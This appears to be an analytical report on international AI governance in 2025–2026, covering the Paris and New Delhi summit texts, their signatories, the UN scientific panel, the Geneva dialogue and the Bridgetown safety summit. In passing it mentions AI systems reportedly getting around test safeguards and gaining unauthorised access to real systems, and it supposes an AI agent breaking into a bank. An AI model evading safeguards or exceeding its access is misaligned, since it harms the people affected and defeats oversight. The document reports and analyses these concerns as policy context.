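The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi are both non-binding. They differ more than their similar language about sharing AI's benefits suggests:

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Threats to information integrity, market concentration, inequality, energy use | Demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources |
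| Rights | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection, intellectual property | None named |
| Frontier risks | None named, but praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | None named; "potential security aspects" need more study |
| Access and capacity | Help for developing countries to build AI; a platform for public-interest projects | Affordable access to AI resources; a voluntary charter; platforms for sharing tools and examples |
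| Work | Observatories to study AI's effects on jobs | Voluntary principles for retraining workers |
| International governance | Support for a UN panel and dialogue | Cooperation that respects "national sovereignty" |

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to safety in the main text of the Bletchley summit, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. One of the six in the Paris text is only the name of the Bletchley summit.

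Critics objected most to the disappearance of frontier risks, but the Paris and New Delhi texts also leave out bias, discrimination, privacy and surveillance. The Paris text does cover human rights and threats to information. The governments in New Delhi named no way AI might harm a person, apart from its use of resources.

Some praise for the New Delhi declaration is for things it doesn't contain. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the declaration's emphasis on transparency and multilingual models, but those subjects appear in a separate set of company promises.

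The main text was also nearly finished before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft from 10 February, and the final version differs from it by little more than corrections to the English. Governments may have changed earlier drafts in private, but researchers' remarks in New Delhi are unlikely to have affected the wording.

### Who signed and who refused

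Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris. India was the only South Asian signatory. The US and UK refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. A British spokesperson quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. A note on the statement limits it to civilian uses of AI, which would have made national security hard to discuss fully and ruled out the moratorium on weapons that Encode wanted.

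Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cites reports that American officials objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

A year later the US and the UK both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive". The absence of those words would explain the American signature, though it doesn't prove that India removed them to please Washington. The British signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text has less about global governance than the Paris statement and only a few general phrases about security, so it hardly meets the objections Britain had raised. Downing Street denied in 2025 that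 it was following the US.

The New Delhi list kept growing after the summit. It had 88 names on 21 February and 91 three days later, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By April, Singh and colleagues counted 92 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. A list of the first 89 already shows a wider spread than in Paris:

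| Countries that signed | Paris | New Delhi (first 89 names) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10 |
| South Asia | 1 | 6 |

Bhutan, Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka were among the newcomers. Pakistan wasn't on the list, and neither were Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had all signed in Paris. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement with the text. Pakistan's relations with India are reason enough not to sign an Indian declaration, and the others may have been slow to get approval.

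### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies and research groups signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI from India, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They voluntarily promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says the usage information should help governments understand effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

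Both promises address real complaints. A ministry in Dhaka can't easily plan for job losses if only a company in San Francisco knows what Bangladeshis use its chatbot for. But some signatories were already doing much of this, so they could keep their promises without changing what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI had published studies in 2025 of how people used their chatbots, and OpenAI had released its test of knowledge about India.

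The promises are also limited to measurement. A company that properly tests its model and finds that it gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English has kept its promise, whether or not it fixes the model. The Seoul commitments were voluntary too, but they at least set out when a company should stop developing a model.

### A research network for the Global South

Researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit on 20 February. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names five founding partners: Digital Futures Lab and Ravindran's centre in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and the International Innovation Corps, which began at the University of Chicago. Other organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America joined them. They planned five projects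 for the following year:

- tests of AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data company Karya
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, applied to AI's effects on work in the Global South
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

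Speakers at the launch explained why translating an English test isn't enough. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this literally means that she has "thrown away water", and a model that doesn't understand it could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub hypothesized that a farming tool with a male voice might increase the risk of violence against women in very unequal households, which a laboratory in London would be unlikely to think of testing.

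The network's projects are closer to what Indian and African researchers had been asking for than anything in the declaration is. Its plan to advise on procurement is especially useful, because a government that can't regulate a foreign company can still refuse to buy from it. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's IndiaAI Mission, hoped the network would help companies keep their promise on languages.

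It is less clear who will pay for the work. Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data, but Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions no overall budget. If the network depends on companies for money or access, it may find it awkward to publish results that embarrass them. Ravindran also warned that similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. Unless they coordinate, they could compete for the same few specialists and donors. The launch showed what the network's members wanted to study, but they will have to complete tests before anyone can tell whether companies or governments act on the results.

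### Whether the summits came to reflect most countries' concerns

Singh and colleagues view the New Delhi summit favourably. They say it established that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. They aren't entirely neutral, because Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups. But many African governments and the delegates in Shanghai had asked for access, and more countries in the global South signed this text than the earlier ones.

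*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports the opposite view from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Brakel said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome left these issues out. Stuart Russell was more positive and called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments.

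Brakel is right about the omissions, but it would be unfair to blame them on the Global South's priorities. Safety had already received less emphasis at the Paris summit. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in its institute's name. India kept "safety" in its institute's name, and its committee had listed loss of control among the risks three months before the New Delhi summit.

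Some people from the regions had wanted the summit to address safety. In September 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues asked India to use it for a "renewed focus on the risks of advanced AI systems". They argued that safety makes investment in technology pay off, citing the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power.

A bigger weakness of the favourable verdict is that the declaration reflects few of the harms that people in these countries had named. Of Encode's five objectives, only the use of AI for development is prominent in it. The declaration doesn't mention safety institutes, weapons or human rights, and language bias came up only in the companies' promises. India's own guidelines list more harms than the declaration from the summit it hosted. The New Delhi summit therefore reflected the goals of governments in the South much better than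 the concerns of researchers there.

Even on access, the governments promised little. They mostly "take note" of voluntary charters and platforms, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter on sharing AI resources. One of the platforms, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. Singh and colleagues sensibly suggest adding projects that failed or hurt people, since a health ministry needs to know about those before it buys a similar system.

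India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in the country within two years. Two Indian conglomerates had pledged about that much, but over much longer periods. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. If they spend evenly, they would invest only about $50 billion in the first two years, and other investors would have to supply the rest of the $200 billion.

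Data centres also cause one of the few harms the declaration acknowledges. Most of India's are in water-scarce cities, and Singh and colleagues point out that developers don't need a comprehensive environmental assessment to build one. They cite an estimate that the industry's water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Their figure of 25.5 million litres per megawatt implies only about 38 billion litres for the 1,500 megawatts India had in 2025, so the amount is uncertain. But they expect capacity to grow sixfold by 2030, and India's efficiency guidelines for data centres are only advisory.

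## The United Nations panel, the Geneva dialogue and the Bridgetown summit, 2026

The governments that hosted the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi, chose whom to invite, whereas all 193 members of the United Nations, including small countries, have a seat there. In 2026 the UN appointed its scientific panel on AI, held a global dialogue in Geneva and joined Barbados in hosting a summit on AI safety. Governments from the Global South used these meetings to ask for a role in making the rules, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether anyone should slow frontier AI.

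### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also set up the yearly dialogue. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the final list. No more than two members could come from any one country, and all serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

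The Assembly approved the list of panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay opposed. The US called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers, although two of its members are American. About 70 countries didn't vote.

China also has two members. Other members include Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines; Maria Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler; and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the separate International AI Safety Report. The panel's seats are spread much more widely than the writing of that report, because no country can have more than two members. Almost all of the report's 2026 writers worked in Europe or North America. But the panel's limit applies to nationality, so a Nigerian or Indian member may have spent an entire career at an American university.

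The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July, five months after its appointment. Its mandate is to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do, so it doesn't have to rank harms. It also can't cover military uses of AI.

The panel's choice of subjects still gives some idea of its priorities. On 22 November, the day before the summit in Barbados, it released a brief on building capacity, which recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where they fail or are unsafe. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) includes a warning that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. Singapore's testers and African researchers had already made the same point. The UN panel has now made it to every government, though its recommendation doesn't fund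 the testing.

### Where governments agreed in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations took part. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting.

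Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because it would mean that only 52 had. At least 62 of the countries in Geneva had signed the New Delhi declaration, since it had 92 signatories by April and at most 30 UN members were missing from Geneva. All of UNESCO's members had also adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Guterres was probably thinking of a 2024 UN report, which found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Geneva brought in many governments that those initiatives had left out, but not all of them were new to the subject.

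The co-chairs wrote a summary that describes four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage of a system's life.
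- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every country belongs to it.

Most of the New Delhi declaration's promises to poorer countries were about access to AI rather than capacity. Access lets a health ministry use a foreign chatbot in its clinics, but the ministry needs capacity to find out whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language, and to stop using it if it does.

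The four points also bring back human rights, which the New Delhi text had left out. They don't mention loss of control, cyberattacks, disinformation or job losses, though delegates may well have discussed all of these, since the list covers only what they agreed on. The points aren't commitments, because the co-chairs were reporting their own impression and no government had to sign it.

Civil society groups tried to influence the summary before it came out. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs for involving different groups, listed gaps in the discussions, and asked for a more inclusive and rights-based approach at the next dialogue. The summary's point about human rights fits that request, but UN texts on AI had contained similar language for years, so the groups deserve little credit for it. Because the Global Network Initiative is an international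 coalition whose members include large technology companies, its report is a poor substitute for a ranking of AI risks by African, Asian or Latin American groups.

### Slowing frontier AI without "gatekeeping"

By the General Assembly's annual debate in September, AI had become a common subject for heads of government. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, gave a figure of 128 delegations, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Neither count shows what the speakers were worried about.

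*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments. Pakistan took the most careful position on whether companies should slow down. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

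The effect of a ceiling on model capability would depend on how governments enforced it. A simple ceiling would help countries that are behind, because the leading companies would have to wait while others caught up. The danger for Pakistan is that a ceiling might come with other rules, such as licences to train large models, restrictions on selling chips, or safety tests that only the richest companies can afford. Companies that already had the best models could then keep them and set the conditions for everyone else. Dar's two positions are therefore consistent, and they give negotiators something specific to work on.

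Nigeria was much less sympathetic. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but emphasized health, education, farming and productivity more. This is surprising because Nigeria's national AI strategy was one of only two, out of the 14 Iluobe and Selvan read, that they rated high on safety. The government may have changed its mind, or it may want officials to manage risks at home while it attracts investors abroad. Either way, reading only one of these texts would give a misleading picture of Nigeria's priorities.

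Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to setting rules in advance. He said that government control over AI innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else could create. He promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Dar shared his worry about a few people controlling the technology, but was concerned about companies as well as governments.

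### Who should write the rules

Several governments cared at least as much about who made the rules as about what the rules contained. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for AI because AI would affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in writing them. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards that others had written.

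Lamola and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, both connected AI to their countries' minerals. This is an attempt to gain bargaining power, since a country that can withhold something useful is harder to ignore than one that only asks for fairness. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, not AI chips, so withholding it would hurt carmakers and phone companies more than AI laboratories.

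Countries included in the talks would still have to agree on what kind of rules to write. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention, which would bind the countries that joined it. Japan pointed to the voluntary Hiroshima code. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop and use its own models according to its own goals, a right that a convention could limit, depending on its terms. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the technology's basic benefits.

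Jahangir and Hendrix chose short passages from long speeches, and the 11 governments they cover are a small part of the UN. The passages are enough to show that Southern governments had no common position, but not which position was most widely held.

### The non-European signatures on the Nordic call

The leaders of Finland and Norway tried to gather support for stricter control of frontier AI just before the September debate. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) came out on 21 September, after what it describes as AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three requests:

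- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

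The 22 signatures at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Nine of the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other eleven were European, or twelve if Türkiye is counted as European. No Latin American or South Asian country signed at the launch, and neither did the US, China or the UK.

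Global Issues reported that 32 countries and the Commission had signed by 20 November. If no signatory had withdrawn, the non-European total was between nine and 21, depending on how many of the 12 newcomers were European.

The presidents of Kenya and South Africa both signed, so at least some African leaders care about more than harms from systems already in use. Their support is also consistent with what South Africa's foreign minister asked for three days later, because a country can want both limits on frontier AI and a say in setting them. But signing required little of either government, since neither country has a frontier company that would have to delay a model, and agreeing to "explore" an institution doesn't commit them to fund or obey one.

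The call's request for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it is addressed to companies, which can't impose a legal duty on themselves. Governments would have to pass laws, and the call includes no request for them to do so.

### Who came to Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety, a hybrid meeting, in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, but Xinhua reported in Chinese that more than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. The guests announced beforehand included ministers from Finland and Norway, heads of safety institutes, members of the UN panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

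The organisers left military uses off the agenda, but Guterres told the audience that it was unacceptable for a machine to choose whom to kill. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had ended two days earlier without a decision on binding rules. One of the roundtables covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

The meeting produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks.

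Accounts of the summit differed in emphasis. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call. Xinhua's summary of the Call to Action is about investment in poorer countries. Both accounts are plausible, because participants could support both control of frontier models and money for the South.

### A framework within a year

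At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on an AI risk management framework and to finish it within a year. According to allAfrica, he wanted countries to agree on safeguards, standards, ways to test models and minimum transparency rules. Independent bodies would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and every country would get help to apply the framework.

Before the summit, Gill said the framework would be "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes it easier for governments such as India's to accept, since each could adapt it to national goals. It also makes the promise of independent oversight hard to keep, because an overseer with no legal powers can publish its findings but can't make a company hand over a model for testing. The Finnish and Norwegian call at least raised the possibility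 of an institution that could enable verification.

Guterres went further in his closing remarks, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require companies to slow down whenever testing fell behind. Smith also said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he wanted it to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South. Both views could hold if companies slowed the development of stronger models while poorer countries adopted existing ones. But with faster adoption, more hospitals and banks would depend on systems nobody has tested locally, and Microsoft sells many of those systems.

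### Liability, a "kill switch" and shared chips

In a public conversation at the summit, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" that would block a company's models in an emergency, and said "it has to be a condition of the sale".

Making the laboratory pay would give it a reason to prevent harm in countries too small to affect its profits. It would also do the opposite of what Milei had promised two months earlier. Suppose a company in Buenos Aires runs an agent that robs a bank in Bridgetown. Limited liability usually means the owners can lose only what they invested, so if the company has $50,000 and the bank lost $5 million, the bank might recover 1% of its loss. Under Mottley's approach, the bank could also claim against the laboratory that built the agent's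 model. But it would first have to show which model was responsible and then get a foreign court to enforce the claim, and Barbados can't solve either problem alone.

A kill switch would help with a different kind of failure. If a tax office bought an AI service that began changing people's records, the government could shut it off. The switch wouldn't stop an attack from abroad, because the attacker would be accessing the model in another country, and it wouldn't disable open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Shutting off the service could also do damage if hospitals depended on it.

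The other difficulty is that Barbados has little bargaining power. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there and lose little. Macron offered a way around this, arguing that companies should get access to markets only if they accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Companies would find it much harder to withdraw if many countries demanded a kill switch together.

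Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Sharing makes sense for small states. If ten countries each needed 1,000 GPUs for three weeks a year and bought their own, they would need 10,000 in total, and each set would sit idle for 49 weeks. One shared set of 1,000 could do the same work in 30 weeks, provided the countries didn't all need it at once. They would still have to agree on who hosts the chips, who pays for the electricity and in what order countries use them.

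### What nobody agreed to

The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so the summit created no new obligations for governments. Guterres asked for a framework, but the participants couldn't adopt one on behalf of the UN's members. They also didn't decide who would draft it, whether companies would have to follow it, or what would count as unsafe. Mottley's answers on liability and the kill switch remained her own position. Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica reports an amount for the investment requested in the Call to Action.

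Guterres, who set the one-year deadline, will also leave office before it passes, at the end of December 2026. Ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next global dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A Caribbean state will therefore help run the first large UN meeting after the summit. American support looks unlikely if President Donald Trump maintains his September position that concerns about AI risks are a "hoax".

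### How capacity became a safety argument

For years, poorer countries had asked for computing power and training mainly to share in AI's benefits. In Bridgetown, Mottley and Guterres presented both as forms of protection. Mottley said a country that can't understand and supervise AI systems can't protect its people. Companies in a few countries build the models, but failures happen wherever people use them, and someone nearby has to notice the failure, stop it and repair the damage.

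Gill's evidence was the World Bank's count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank classes nearly 90 countries as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so high-income countries average between five and six teams each. Even if the six teams in low-income countries are all in different countries, about 19 low-income countries have none.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because rich countries have more banks, power grids and online services to defend. It also doesn't measure how good the teams are, and a response team can't help when a biased program stops someone's welfare payments. Income isn't a perfect guide to vulnerability, since the World Bank classifies tiny Barbados as a high-income country.

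A shortage of such teams can also distort which harms the rest of the world takes seriously. Guterres wanted countries to report serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. A country without anyone to investigate a failed payment system may never find out that an AI agent caused the failure, so it can't report it. Most incidents in an international database would then come from Europe, North America and East Asia, and researchers who used it to rank risks would wrongly conclude that little was going wrong in Malawi or Chad.

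This argument is politically useful because governments that disagree about frontier AI can all accept it. Kenya can support it out of concern about powerful models, and Nigeria can support it without accepting what it calls paranoia. But "capacity" is vague enough to cover almost anything. A regional pool of GPUs may help local companies build products and let researchers run open models without sending private data abroad, but it doesn't provide staff to answer the phone when a hospital's computers fail. The gap between 500 and six is mostly a shortage of trained staff, which chips alone won't fix.

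The proposed funding is also small. Before the Geneva dialogue, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit. Divided equally among about 130 developing countries, it would give each roughly $23 million. Britain spent more than twice that on its safety institute in the first year, and it already had the universities, response teams and courts that many developing countries would have to build.
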